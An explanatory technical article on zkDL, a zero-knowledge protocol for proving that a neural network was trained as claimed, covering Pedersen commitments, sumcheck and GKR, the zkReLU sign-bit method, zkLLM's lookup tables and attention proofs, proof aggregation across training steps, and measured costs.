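# zkDL: zero-knowledge proofs that a neural network was trained as claimed

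## What does zkDL prove, and what tools does it use?

zkDL is a cryptographic protocol that lets the developer of a neural network prove how it trained the network without showing anyone the training data or the network's weights. It belongs to the family of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the party checking them that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Haochen Sun, Tonghe Bai, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang designed it at the University of Waterloo for a particular kind of standoff. A developer says that it trained a model on certain data by a certain procedure. A regulator wants to check. The data and the weights are the developer's most valuable property, so it refuses to hand them over.

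The zkDL paper cites two disputes as examples. Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over its handling of personal data, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion faced copyright claims over the pictures in its training set. Both disputes depended on what had happened during training, which outsiders could not inspect.

### The claim and the threat model

The prover (here, the developer) makes a claim and proves it, and the verifier (here, say, the regulator) checks the proof. They first agree on the network's architecture, the number of training steps, the learning rate and the optimizer, which is the rule for turning gradients into weight changes. The prover then sends commitments to its data and weights. A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data so that the prover cannot change them later. zkDL proves that every update of the committed weights followed the agreed rules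 on the committed data.

The prover may cheat in any computationally feasible way, such as skipping steps, swapping the data or making up weights. Under zkDL's security theorem, if the prover computes even one operation wrongly, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability, a property called soundness. The theorem assumes that the verifier follows the protocol and draws its random challenges honestly, but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives.

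In the first draft, from July 2023, Sun and Zhang (2023) merged the proofs for a network's layers. Bai and Li joined for a rewrite in December 2023, whose method also merged proofs across training steps. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *zkDL*, in volume 20 of *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*.

### Earlier attempts

Most earlier work dealt with inference, where the prover shows that a given output came from a given model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts its history of the field with SafetyNets, a 2017 inference protocol that let the client see the model. By 2021, the zkCNN system could prove the outputs of sizeable image-recognition networks while hiding their weights. Inference is easier to prove than training because it takes a single forward pass. Training adds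 a backward pass and an update, and repeats all three steps thousands of times.

*VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) addresses commercial training, where a client sends its data to a cloud server and worries that the server will bill for 10,000 iterations after running 1,000. The server commits to its intermediate results, the client picks some iterations at random, and the server proves only those. The method covers six algorithms, including small neural networks. Checking 100 iterations would almost certainly catch a server that skipped nine in ten, but if the server tampered with only one iteration out of 10,000, the same check would miss it 99% of the time. The client in VeriML also owns the data, whereas a regulator never sees it.

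Garg, Goel and colleagues had an aim closer to zkDL's in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). Their prover shows that a committed model results from running a stated algorithm on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the dataset. They built it for logistic regression, a model with a single vector of weights. On a 4 GB dataset of 262,144 records, proving took about 70 minutes, plus a preparatory phase that they did not time. The training itself takes about a second in ordinary arithmetic.

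*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to verify training without this cryptography. The developer logs intermediate weights and the data batches used during training. The verifier picks some stretches of the log, reruns them and compares the results. Training needs no change apart from the logging, and the method tolerates small numerical differences between chips.

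zkDL's designers rejected proof of learning for two reasons. Its guarantee is probabilistic, which they think too weak for questions of legitimacy. And its threat model covers only an adversary who wants to forge the log for less computation than honest training would cost. A developer that wanted to plant a backdoor, and would gladly pay full price to do it, falls outside the model. The second objection seems right, since Jia and colleagues define dishonest spoofing as any strategy cheaper than the prover's own work. Garg and colleagues add that proof of learning makes no attempt at zero knowledge: whoever reruns a step needs the data for that step.

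### One training step

zkDL's test case is a fully connected network with $L$ layers and square loss. Write $X = A^{(0)}$ for a batch of inputs, $Y$ for the target outputs, $W^{(\ell)}$ for the weights of layer $\ell$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Each of these arrays of numbers is a tensor. $Z$ stands for a layer's output before its activation function and $A$ for the output after it, while $G$ marks a gradient. The activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One step with plain gradient descent then consists of the following operations.

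| Operation | Formula | Arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward product | $Z^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell-1)} W^{(\ell)}$ | Yes |
| ReLU (hidden layers) | $A^{(\ell)} = \max(0, Z^{(\ell)})$ | No |
| Output error | $G_Z^{(L)} = Z^{(L)} - Y$ | Yes |
| Backward product | $G_A^{(\ell)} = G_Z^{(\ell+1)} (W^{(\ell+1)})^{\top}$ | Yes |
| ReLU gradient | $G_Z^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{1}[Z^{(\ell)} \ge 0] \odot G_A^{(\ell)}$ | No |
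| Weight gradient | $G_W^{(\ell)} = (A^{(\ell-1)})^{\top} G_Z^{(\ell)}$ | Yes |
| Update | $W^{(\ell)} \leftarrow W^{(\ell)} - \eta\, G_W^{(\ell)}$ | Yes, apart from rounding |

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. An operation is arithmetic if it consists only of additions, subtractions and multiplications, which these proof systems handle directly. ReLU and its gradient are not arithmetic because they compare a number with zero. Rounding is not arithmetic either, and zkDL has to round often because of the way it stores numbers.

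### Numbers in a finite field

The proofs work in a finite field, meaning arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$. In zkDL the prime has about 255 bits. Real numbers have to become integers first, so the prover multiplies each one by a fixed scale, here $2^{16}$, and rounds:

$$\mathrm{Rep}(a) = \lfloor a \cdot 2^{16} \rceil \bmod p.$$

The number 1.5 becomes 98,304, and −1.5 becomes $p - 98{,}304$. Values above $p/2$ represent negative numbers. zkDL's experiments kept every real number between $-2^{15}$ and $2^{15}$, so each fits in 32 bits at this scale, and the designers saw no overflow.

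Addition carries over unchanged, but multiplication also multiplies the scales. The square of 98,304 represents 2.25 at scale $2^{32}$, so it must be divided by $2^{16}$ before the next layer can use it. Division in a finite field matches ordinary division only when there is no remainder, so a proof needs separate evidence for each rounding. Comparison is also a problem because a finite field has no order compatible with addition and multiplication. For example, −1 and $p-1$ are the same element, so field arithmetic alone can't establish whether it is less than zero.

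zkDL uses integer arithmetic, which gives the same answer on every chip. Its verifier can therefore require exact equality, whereas proof of learning has to allow a margin of error.

### Commitments

zkDL commits to tensors with the Pedersen scheme. The public parameters are elements $h, g_0, \dots, g_{d-1}$ of a group in which discrete logarithms are hard: given $g$ and $h$, nobody can feasibly find the exponent $x$ with $g = h^x$. To commit to a tensor $S$ with $d$ entries, the prover draws a random $r$ and publishes

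$$\mathrm{com}(S; r) = h^{r} \prod_{i=0}^{d-1} g_i^{S_i}.$$

The commitment is a single group element, however large $S$ is. Because $r$ is uniformly random, $h^r$ is too, so the commitment has the same distribution whatever $S$ contains. Even a verifier with unlimited computing power therefore can't learn anything about $S$ from it.

The commitment binds the prover only as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute. If a prover could open the same commitment to a one-entry tensor with two different values, as $(S, r)$ and as $(S', r')$, then $h^{r} g^{S} = h^{r'} g^{S'}$, so $g = h^{(r-r')/(S'-S)}$ and the prover has found a discrete logarithm. If someone learned to compute discrete logarithms, with a large quantum computer for example, a developer could forge proofs, but the old commitments would still not reveal the data. This suits a developer worried about its secrets, though a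 regulator might prefer commitments that always bind, even if they could someday reveal the data.

In the textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, Thaler (2023) uses "argument" for systems in which convincing proofs of false statements exist but take an impractical amount of computing power to find. By that definition, zkDL is a zero-knowledge argument, though people commonly use the looser term "proof".

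Pedersen commitments are also additive, which means that multiplying the commitments to two tensors gives a valid commitment to their sum. Hyrax, a proof system described by Wahby, Tzialla and colleagues in *Doubly-efficient zkSNARKs without trusted setup*, uses this property. In its square-root version, the prover arranges the tensor's $d$ entries in a square and commits to each row separately, which produces $\sqrt{d}$ group elements instead of one. A 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix therefore needs 1,024 group elements. With this larger commitment, the verifier can check a value computed from the tensor with work on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ instead of $d$. Hyrax also doesn't need a trusted party to generate secret parameters.

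### Multilinear extensions

The values that the verifier checks are usually not entries of the tensor. They are points on a polynomial that passes through all the entries. If the entries carry binary indices $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$, the multilinear extension $\tilde S$ is the unique polynomial, of degree at most one in each variable, that equals $S_b$ at every binary $b$:

$$\tilde S(v) = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}^n} S_b\, \tilde\beta(v,b), \qquad \tilde\beta(v,b) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(v_i b_i + (1-v_i)(1-b_i)\big).$$

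For a tensor with the two entries 3 and 5, this is the straight line $\tilde S(x) = 3(1-x) + 5x = 3 + 2x$. It gives 3 at $x=0$, 5 at $x=1$, and 17 at $x=7$, where the tensor has no entry.

The extension's values outside the tensor let the verifier detect changes to it. If a cheating prover changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes $3 + 3x$, which meets the old one only at $x = 0$. A check at a random point of the field therefore catches the change unless the verifier draws 0. In general, the extensions of two different tensors with $n$ binary indices agree at a random point with probability at most $n/p$. A tensor with a million entries has $n = 20$, and 20 divided by a 255-bit prime is negligible, so checking one random point can replace a million comparisons.

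To open $\tilde S(v)$ under Hyrax, the verifier combines the row commitments into a commitment to a weighted sum of the rows, and the prover shows that this sum gives the claimed value. The proof grows only with the logarithm of $d$.

### The sumcheck protocol

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so zkDL proves matrix products with the sumcheck protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The protocol reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about the summed polynomial's value at one random point. The short non-interactive proofs with the fastest known provers are based on sumcheck, according to *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* by Bagad, Domb and Thaler.

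The course notes of zkDL Camp, which is unrelated to the zkDL protocol despite its name, give a small example. Modulo 11, the tensor with entries 3, 4, 1 and 2 has the extension $\tilde f(x_1, x_2) = 3 - 2x_1 + x_2$. Suppose the prover claims that the entries sum to 10.

1. The prover adds up over $x_2$ only and sends the polynomial $g_1(x) = \tilde f(x,0) + \tilde f(x,1) = 7 - 4x$. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 7 + 3 = 10$.
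2. The verifier draws a random number, say 5, and computes $g_1(5) = -13 = 9$ modulo 11. The prover now has to justify the 9.
3. The prover sends $g_2(x) = \tilde f(5, x) = 4 + x$. The verifier checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 4 + 5 = 9$.
4. The verifier draws another number, say 2, and gets $g_2(2) = 6$. It accepts if $\tilde f(5,2)$ really is 6, which it is.

A prover who claimed a sum of 9 would have to send a false $g_1$ in the first round. Two different straight lines agree in at most one point, so the false line gives the right value at the verifier's random number with probability at most 1/11. If it gives a wrong value, the prover has to lie again in the next round. With a 255-bit prime in place of 11, the probability of escaping detection this way is negligible.

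For a forward product, the verifier picks random points $u_0$ and $u_1$ and the two parties run sumcheck on

$$\tilde Z(u_0, u_1) = \sum_{i} \tilde A(u_0, i)\, \tilde W(i, u_1).$$

If the layer has 1,024 inputs, this takes ten rounds, each with one polynomial of degree two. At the end, the verifier needs only one value of $\tilde A$ and one of $\tilde W$, and it can check the value of $\tilde W$ against the commitment to the weights. The verifier doesn't have to compute the product itself, which takes about 67 million multiplications for a batch of 64 examples and a layer with 1,024 outputs.

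These polynomials would leak information about the secret tensors if the prover sent them in the clear. In Wahby and colleagues' protocol, the prover sends commitments to its messages instead, and the additive property lets the verifier run its checks on the commitments. zkDL also uses a zero-knowledge variant of sumcheck.

### The GKR protocol

That leaves the value of $\tilde A$, which the verifier cannot look up if the prover has not committed to $A$. The GKR protocol, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008, deals with such intermediate results by passing the claim down to the layer below. It treats a computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications in layers, numbered from 0 at the output to $D$ at the input. With $\tilde V_i$ for the extension of the values in layer $i$, the layers obey

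$$\tilde V_i(z) = \sum_{x,y} \Big[ \widetilde{\mathrm{add}}_i(z,x,y)\big(\tilde V_{i+1}(x) + \tilde V_{i+1}(y)\big) + \widetilde{\mathrm{mult}}_i(z,x,y)\, \tilde V_{i+1}(x)\, \tilde V_{i+1}(y) \Big],$$

where $\mathrm{add}_i$ and $\mathrm{mult}_i$ describe the public wiring: each is 1 if gate $z$ adds, or multiplies, the values at $x$ and $y$, and 0 otherwise. Running sumcheck on this formula turns a claim about layer $i$ into two claims about layer $i+1$, which the parties merge into one before going on. After $D$ rounds of this, only a claim about the input remains, and the verifier checks it against a commitment. The prover never has to commit to anything in between.

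Applied directly to training, GKR would start from the final weights and work back through every layer of every step to the first batch. zkDL breaks up that long chain with a circuit design called FAC4DNN. The formula above allows only additions and multiplications, so zkDL also has to handle the ReLU in every hidden layer, which compares values with zero between one matrix product and the next.

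## How does zkDL prove a ReLU, and why did zkLLM replace the method?

No practical polynomial can replace ReLU's comparison with zero. A polynomial that equalled 1 on every negative 32-bit integer and 0 on the rest would have $2^{31}$ roots, so its degree would exceed two billion, far too high for a sumcheck.

Some earlier systems for provable training avoided the problem by replacing ReLU with the square function or a low-degree polynomial that approximates ReLU. Sun and colleagues object that these substitutes depart from the networks people actually train. For example, the square function outputs 9 for both −3 and 3, while ReLU outputs 0 and 3.

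The other known approach is to have the prover write each number in binary, so that the sign becomes one of the digits. General-purpose proof systems can do this, but slowly. In tests for the first draft of zkDL, handling the digits took over 90% of the proving time. zkReLU, zkDL's proof for ReLU and its gradient, also uses binary digits but tries to handle them more efficiently.

### One sign bit for both passes

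Let $s$ be 1 if $Z$ is negative and 0 otherwise, and let $Z'$ and $G_A'$ be the pre-activation and the incoming gradient after division by the scale and rounding. Then

$$A = (1-s)\,Z', \qquad G_Z = (1-s)\,G_A'.$$

If $s = 0$, the number and its gradient both pass through, and if $s = 1$, both become zero. The backward pass therefore doesn't need a separate comparison. Once the verifier has checked $s$ and the two roundings, it only has multiplications left to check.

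### The checks on the digits

$Z$ and $G_A$ are products of matrices that are each scaled by $2^R$, so their entries are scaled by $2^{2R}$. zkReLU assumes that each entry is a signed integer of $Q+R$ bits, which is 48 bits at the scale of $2^{16}$ and the range used in zkDL's experiments.

The prover commits to the binary digits $B_0, \dots, B_{Q+R-1}$ of every entry of $Z$, and to the digits $C_0, \dots, C_{Q+R-1}$ of every entry of $G_A$. Together these digits form the auxiliary input, or aux. The last digit is the sign bit and counts negatively, as in ordinary computer arithmetic. The digits have to recombine to the original number:

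$$Z = \sum_{j=0}^{Q+R-2} 2^j B_j \;-\; 2^{Q+R-1} B_{Q+R-1}.$$

The same equation must hold for $G_A$ and the digits $C_j$. Each digit also has to be 0 or 1, which is a polynomial condition:

$$B_j \odot (B_j - 1) = 0, \qquad C_j \odot (C_j - 1) = 0.$$

The rounded value follows from the digits by addition alone:

$$Z' = \sum_{j=R}^{Q+R-2} 2^{j-R} B_j \;-\; 2^{Q-1} B_{Q+R-1} \;+\; B_{R-1}.$$

Dropping the lowest $R$ digits rounds down. Adding back the highest dropped digit, $B_{R-1}$, rounds to the nearest integer instead, with halves going up. $G_A'$ follows from the $C_j$ in the same way. With $s = B_{Q+R-1}$, the two products above then give $A$ and $G_Z$.

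For a small example, take $Q = R = 4$, so that the prover divides 8-bit values by 16 and rounds.

| Number | Digits, sign bit first | Recombined | Divided by 16 and rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z = 90$ | 0101 1010 | 64 + 16 + 8 + 2 | 6 |
| $Z = -90$ | 1010 0110 | −128 + 32 + 4 + 2 | −6 |
| $G_A = 40$ | 0010 1000 | 32 + 8 | 3 |

For $Z = 90$, the sign bit is 0, so $A = 6$ and $G_Z = 3$. For $Z = -90$, the sign bit is 1, so $A$ and $G_Z$ are both 0.

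Suppose a dishonest prover wants the unit with $Z = -90$ to stay active. It flips the sign bit and commits to 0010 0110. Those digits recombine to 38, so the first check fails.

A dishonest prover might try to switch off the unit with $Z = 90$ by committing to the digits 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. These recombine correctly, since −128 + 128 + 64 + 16 + 8 + 2 = 90, and the sign bit marks the number as negative. But the binary check fails because $b(b-1)$ is 2 instead of 0 for a digit of 2.

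The digits also guard against overflow. If a value exceeded its range, the prover could not complete the proof because no set of digits would recombine to that value. Eight binary digits, for example, cannot represent 200 as a signed integer.

### Merging the checks

A hidden layer with 1,024 units and a batch of 64 examples has about 6.3 million digits at 48 bits per number. The verifier can't test them one at a time, and it isn't allowed to see them because they are secret.

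The matrix products leave the verifier with claims about $\tilde Z$, $\tilde G_A$, $\tilde A$ and $\tilde G_Z$ at random points. Since the digits determine all four tensors, the prover can restate each claim as a sum over aux. With $i$ for the position in the tensor and $s_j$ for the place value of digit $j$ (including the minus sign on the last one), the claim about $Z$ becomes

$$\tilde Z(u) = \sum_{i} \tilde\beta(u,i) \sum_{j} s_j\, B_{i,j}.$$

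The binary check becomes another sum, taken at a random point $v$:

$$0 = \sum_{i,j} \tilde\beta\big(v,(i,j)\big)\, B_{i,j}\,(B_{i,j}-1).$$

The parties multiply each of these claims by a random weight and add them up. If any claim is false, the total is correct only if the errors cancel, which has negligible probability in a field this large. One sumcheck on the total therefore covers the recombination, the binary check, the rounding and the products with the sign bit. It ends in a claim about the extension of aux, which the prover proves with a single opening of the commitment.

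This also handles the intermediate activations, which the prover never committed to, because a claim about $\tilde A$ becomes a claim about committed digits.

### Soundness, and a slip in the appendix

zkReLU is sound by Lemma C.1 in the December 2023 version. If the verifier accepts, then $A$ and $G_Z$ are the correct ReLU output and gradient for the given $Z$ and $G_A$, except with negligible probability.

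The argument relies on each number having only one binary form. Two different strings of $Q+R$ binary digits represent different integers, and those integers differ by less than $2^{Q+R}$. Because the prime $p$ is much larger than that, they can't be equal modulo $p$ either. A prover that passes both checks has therefore committed to the true digits, including the sign bit.

The binary check works only if the verifier draws the random point $v$ after the prover has committed to aux. In Appendix A, however, Sun and colleagues have the prover draw it. The prover could then commit to the digits 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 from the example and choose $v$ as the index of a digit that is 0 or 1. The weight $\tilde\beta$ would be 0 at every other index, so the check would pass.

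This seems to be a mistake in the write-up rather than the design. In the first draft, the verifier sends its randomness only after the prover has committed to the digits, and the text warns that other orders may allow forged proofs. But a programmer who followed the appendix exactly would build a system that a developer could fool.

The first draft, by Sun and Zhang, checked the digits with inner-product arguments, which are proofs about the sum of products of two committed vectors. The later version uses sumcheck instead. On a two-layer network of width 64 with a batch of 64, the first draft's method took 0.13 seconds per update, against 210 seconds for naive bit decomposition. Much of that gap comes from how badly the naive method scales, since its time roughly quadrupled with each doubling of the batch.

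### tlookup: proving that values lie in a table

The first draft also rejected lookup tables for training. Earlier table-based proofs had covered only inference in networks with 8-bit numbers, and tables for larger numbers would have taken too much memory. Nine months later, *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) returned to tables with a way to keep them small.

zkLLM is a system for proving the outputs of large language models. Its basic tool, tlookup, proves that every entry of a secret tensor $S$ appears somewhere in a public table $T$. It uses the fact that this is true exactly when there are numbers $m_j$ for which

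$$\sum_i \frac{1}{X+S_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{X+T_j}$$

holds as an identity in $X$. An honest prover takes $m_j$ to be the number of times that $T_j$ occurs in $S$. If the table is (0, 1, 2, 3) and the secret tensor is (1, 3, 1, 1), both sides are $3/(X+1) + 1/(X+3)$. If the secret tensor contained a 5, the left side would include $1/(X+5)$, which blows up at $X = -5$. The right side stays finite there, whatever the prover chooses for the $m_j$.

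The protocol checks the identity at one random point.

1. The prover counts the occurrences and commits to $S$ and $m$.
2. The verifier draws a random number $\beta$.
3. The prover computes $U_i = 1/(\beta+S_i)$ and $V_j = 1/(\beta+T_j)$ and commits to both.
4. The two parties run one sumcheck, which shows that $\sum_i U_i = \sum_j m_j V_j$, that every $U_i(\beta+S_i)$ is 1, and that every $V_j(\beta+T_j)$ is 1.

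The last two conditions use multiplication to prove the divisions. A graphics processor can work on all the entries at once, whereas the older lookup arguments mostly run in sequence.

To prove that $y = f(x)$, the parties use a table of pairs $(t, f(t))$. The verifier draws a random $\alpha$, and the prover shows that $x + \alpha y$ appears among the values $t + \alpha f(t)$. A false pair can match any given table entry for at most one value of $\alpha$, so the chance of a match is negligible.

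For a ReLU with rounding, zkLLM splits $Z$ into a rounded part and a remainder, each with its own table. In the 8-bit example, $-90 = 16 \cdot (-6) + 6$. One table pairs each of the 16 rounded values with its ReLU, from (−8, 0) to (7, 7), and the other lists the 16 possible remainders, from −8 to 7. To keep the unit active, a dishonest prover would need a pair such as (−6, 6), which the table doesn't contain. The two tables have 32 entries in total, whereas a single table for all 8-bit inputs would have 256. The difference is much greater for larger numbers, because the sizes of the two tables add instead of multiplying. If the remainder table is too large for memory, the prover can split the remainder again.

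zkReLU's condition $b(b-1) = 0$ is in effect a lookup in a table with two entries, 0 and 1. Larger tables let the prover commit to a few large digits instead of dozens of binary ones. The time saved is probably smaller than the drop in the number of digits suggests, because committing to a binary digit costs at most one group multiplication, while the $U_i$ are full-sized field elements.

The stronger reason to switch is that a lookup table can hold the values of any function of one variable. zkReLU works because a ReLU's output is either zero or the input itself, and the sign bit determines which. Modern language models mostly use smoother activation functions, such as GELU and SwiGLU, whose outputs don't follow from the sign. zkLLM also uses lookups for layer normalization, a step that rescales each token's activations. One lookup scales the number down, and a second takes the inverse square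 root of the result. Peng and colleagues describe other work that cuts long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits to handle sigmoid, GELU, softmax and max-pooling as well as ReLU.

### zkAttn: the attention mechanism

Attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on other tokens, poses a harder problem. It first computes a row of scores $z$ for each token with a matrix product, and then turns them into weights with the softmax function,

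$$y_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Each weight depends on every score in its row, so a direct lookup would need a table of all possible rows. That table would be too large to build even for rows of a few dozen scores.

zkAttn, zkLLM's proof for attention, removes this dependence by subtracting a constant from the row. With $\hat z = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$, the weights are simply $y_i = e^{z_i - \hat z}$, so each one is a function of a single number. For the scores 1 and 0, the constant is about 1.313 and the weights are about 0.731 and 0.269.

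The prover computes $\hat z$ but doesn't prove that it calculated the logarithm correctly. Instead, it proves that the weights in each row add up to 1. Every weight falls as $\hat z$ rises, so only one value of $\hat z$ makes them add up to 1.

That leaves the exponential. Write the non-negative integer $x$ for the scaled difference $\hat z - z_i$. A table for a million possible values of $x$ would be large, but exponentials turn sums into products. If $x = x_0 + 1024\,x_1$, then

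$$e^{-cx} = e^{-cx_0} \cdot e^{-1024\,c\,x_1},$$

where $c$ accounts for the scaling. Two tables with 1,024 entries each are therefore enough, and the prover multiplies the results. zkLLM saves more work at both ends: if one of the highest digits isn't zero, the weight is so small that the table gives 0, and the lowest digits change the result so little that zkLLM replaces their factor with 1. A second matrix product then combines the weights with the values that the tokens contribute.

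Because the constant and the table entries are rounded, the weights in a row rarely add up to exactly 1. The verifier accepts any total within a fixed tolerance, so the prover has a little freedom that it doesn't have in zkDL's ReLU. The zkLLM paper bounds the resulting error, and the tables are chosen to keep it small.

Sun and colleagues report that zkLLM generates a proof of an entire inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The proof is under 200 kB, and the verifier checks it in one to three seconds.

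### Inference and training

zkLLM proves inference, not training. Its designers have in mind an investigator who sends prompts to a model on a cloud service and wants to be sure that the answers came from that model. The proof gives no evidence of how the developer arrived at the committed weights, so a developer that trained on stolen data could still produce valid zkLLM proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes up proofs of training for language models.

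Inference proofs still take a lot of computation in 2026, and some researchers are trying to use cheaper hardware rather than prove larger models. *NanoZK* (2026) reports proofs on an ordinary processor for an attention layer of width 256 and a full transformer block of width 128. Its figures for a model the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, are only projections. The motive for this work has also broadened. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues worry about providers that secretly run a smaller model to save money.

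Sun's University of Waterloo project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, describes zkDL's treatment of ReLU and its backpropagation as "now superseded by zkLLM's tlookup". zkLLM's ReLU example covers only the forward pass, but adding a table column with 1 for non-negative inputs and 0 for negative ones would also supply the gradient. Switching to tlookup changes only the evidence that the prover gives for each ReLU. FAC4DNN handles the separate task of combining that evidence across many layers and training steps.

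## How are the proofs of many steps merged, and what do they cost?

FAC4DNN ("flat arithmetic circuit for a deep neural network") splits GKR's long chain of claims at the ReLUs. The digits the prover commits to for zkReLU already determine each ReLU's inputs and outputs, and separate commitments fix the data and weights. The verifier can therefore check any layer of any training step without first checking the layers before it.

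Each layer can be checked separately. In step 900, for example, the inputs to layer 5 follow from the committed digits of layer 4, its outputs must match the committed digits of layer 5, and the prover has committed to its weights. Whether the matrix product is correct depends only on these values. If the prover cheated in layer 4, the check on layer 4 fails regardless of layer 5. The weights connect the steps, because the update in step 900 must produce the same committed weights that step 901 starts from.

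Training has to run in order, but the prover has all the numbers from training before it starts the proof, so it can work on every layer and step at once. Thousands of the checks also have the same form, so the prover and verifier can merge them.

### One sumcheck for many products

Suppose the prover has to show that $N$ matrix products of the same shape are correct. It stacks the $N$ left-hand matrices into one tensor $A$, the right-hand matrices into $W$ and the results into $Z$, with a new index $n$ for the position in the stack. Matrices of slightly different shapes can join the stack after padding with zeros. The verifier then picks a random point $w$ for the new index, along with the usual $u_0$ and $u_1$, and the claim becomes

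$$\tilde Z(w,u_0,u_1) = \sum_{n} \tilde\beta(w,n) \sum_i \tilde A(n,u_0,i)\,\tilde W(n,i,u_1).$$

The inner sum is the one used to prove a single product. The outer sum adds the $N$ products with random weights, so an error in any of them changes the total except with negligible probability.

A small example in ordinary integers has two products, $2\cdot 3=6$ and $4\cdot 5=20$. The verifier picks $w=3$, which gives the products the weights $1-3$ and $3$. The claim is

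$$(1-3)\cdot 6 + 3\cdot 20 = 48.$$

The line through the left-hand factors 2 and 4 is $2+2v$, and the line through 3 and 5 is $3+2v$. The weight at position $v$ is $5v-2$. The prover sends

$$g(v) = (5v-2)(2+2v)(3+2v),$$

and the verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1) = -12+60 = 48$. It then picks $v=2$, where $g(2)=336$. Everyone knows the first factor, which is 8 at this point, so the verifier divides it out and gets 42. The prover now only has to show that $6\cdot 7=42$. The two multiplications have become one, and the verifier can check the 6 and the 7 against the commitments to the stacks.

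If the prover had committed to 21 instead of 20, the claimed total would be $-12+63=51$, and the honest $g$ would fail because it adds up to 48. The prover could reach 51 by adding $v$ to the product of the two lines. But at $v=2$ the verifier would then check 44 against the committed factors, which still multiply to 42.

With larger stacks, each round halves the number of products. Eight products in each of 1,024 steps make $N=8{,}192$, and reducing these to one takes 13 rounds. The remaining product of two blended matrices takes another ten rounds if the inner dimension is 1,024. Proving the products separately, at ten rounds each, would take 81,920 rounds. The prover still has to process every number in every matrix, but merging reduces the number of messages and commitment openings and makes the work better suited to a graphics processor (GPU).

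### Re-indexing, and the full protocol

Different operations stack the same tensors in different orders. The weights of layer 5 are used in the fifth forward product, but in the backward pass they produce the gradient for layer 4. The weight update uses each step's weights twice, as the result of one step and the starting point of the next. The sumchecks therefore end in claims about these different stacks, but the prover has committed to the tensors only once, in a single order.

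To reconcile them, write $T$ for the committed stack and $\sigma(n)$ for the place in $T$ of the tensor that an operation uses at position $n$. A claim about the operation's own stack $X$ then becomes a claim about $T$:

$$\tilde X(v,u) = \sum_n \tilde\beta(v,n)\,\tilde T(\sigma(n),u).$$

The network's architecture determines $\sigma$, so the verifier knows it. Another sumcheck merges all such claims about $T$ into one claim at one random point.

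The full protocol, Protocol 1 in the zkDL paper, then works as follows.

1. The prover trains the network for $T'$ steps, the aggregation span, and keeps all the tensors, including the digits for zkReLU.
2. It sorts the tensors into classes, such as inputs, weights and digits, then stacks each class and commits to the stack.
3. The verifier sends random numbers.
4. For each kind of operation, the two parties run one sumcheck that covers all layers and all $T'$ steps.
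5. They re-index the resulting claims and merge them into one claim per class.
6. The prover opens each class's commitment at the point in question. The verifier accepts if every value matches.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and colleagues state three theorems about the protocol. One is completeness, which means that the verifier always accepts an honest proof. It holds if ReLU and its gradient are the only non-arithmetic operations in the network and the entries of $Z$ and $G_A$ stay within their range of $Q+R$ bits.

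Soundness holds under the same assumptions, provided the prime is much larger than $2^{Q+R}$ and the commitments are binding. The chance that an error goes undetected in a merged sumcheck is on the order of $\log(N D_{\text{in}} D_{\text{out}})/p$, where $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are the sizes of the sum and of the output. Merging more steps therefore barely weakens security, since a million times as many operations would add only about 20 to the logarithm.

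The zero-knowledge theorem requires the hiding version of Pedersen commitments and a zero-knowledge variant of sumcheck. It states that a simulator, a program given only whether the training was correct, could produce messages that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the real ones. The real messages therefore give a verifier no usable information about the data or the weights. The paper only sketches the proof, which builds the simulator from simulators for the individual sumchecks and commitments.

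The condition on non-arithmetic operations rules out a lot of ordinary training. Image classifiers usually end in a softmax, which zkDL's test case avoids by using square loss. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides by a square root for every weight at every step. The theorems as written don't cover these operations, though FAC4DNN doesn't prevent a designer from adding them with lookup tables like zkLLM's.

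The weight update also requires rounding, because it subtracts tensors with different scales. $G_W$ is a product of two scaled tensors, so its scale is $2^{32}$, while the weights are stored at $2^{16}$. zkReLU's auxiliary input has digits for $Z$ and $G_A$ but none for $G_W$, so the theorems, read literally, do not cover this rounding.

The gap looks repairable, but the repair would add to the prover's work. The test network described below has about 10.5 million weights, so using 16 binary digits for each weight's remainder would add about 168 million digits per step. zkReLU needs about 50 million for the same network at batch size 64. Alternatively, the prover could store the weights at a finer scale, so that a learning rate such as 1/1,024 needs no rounding, but the numbers entering each ReLU would then need more digits.

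### Measured costs

Sun and colleagues tested the merged protocol on one Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU from 2020. They trained a network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 units on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs with 50,000 training images. The table gives the costs per training step at batch size 64.

| Cost per step | No merging | $T'=1$ | $T'=16$ | $T'=1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
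| Proving time (s) | 49 | 6.2 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Commitments (kB) | 750 | 270 | 61 | 8.7 |
| Proof (kB) | 85 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.033 |
| Verifying time (s) | 46 | 6.3 | 0.84 | 0.19 |

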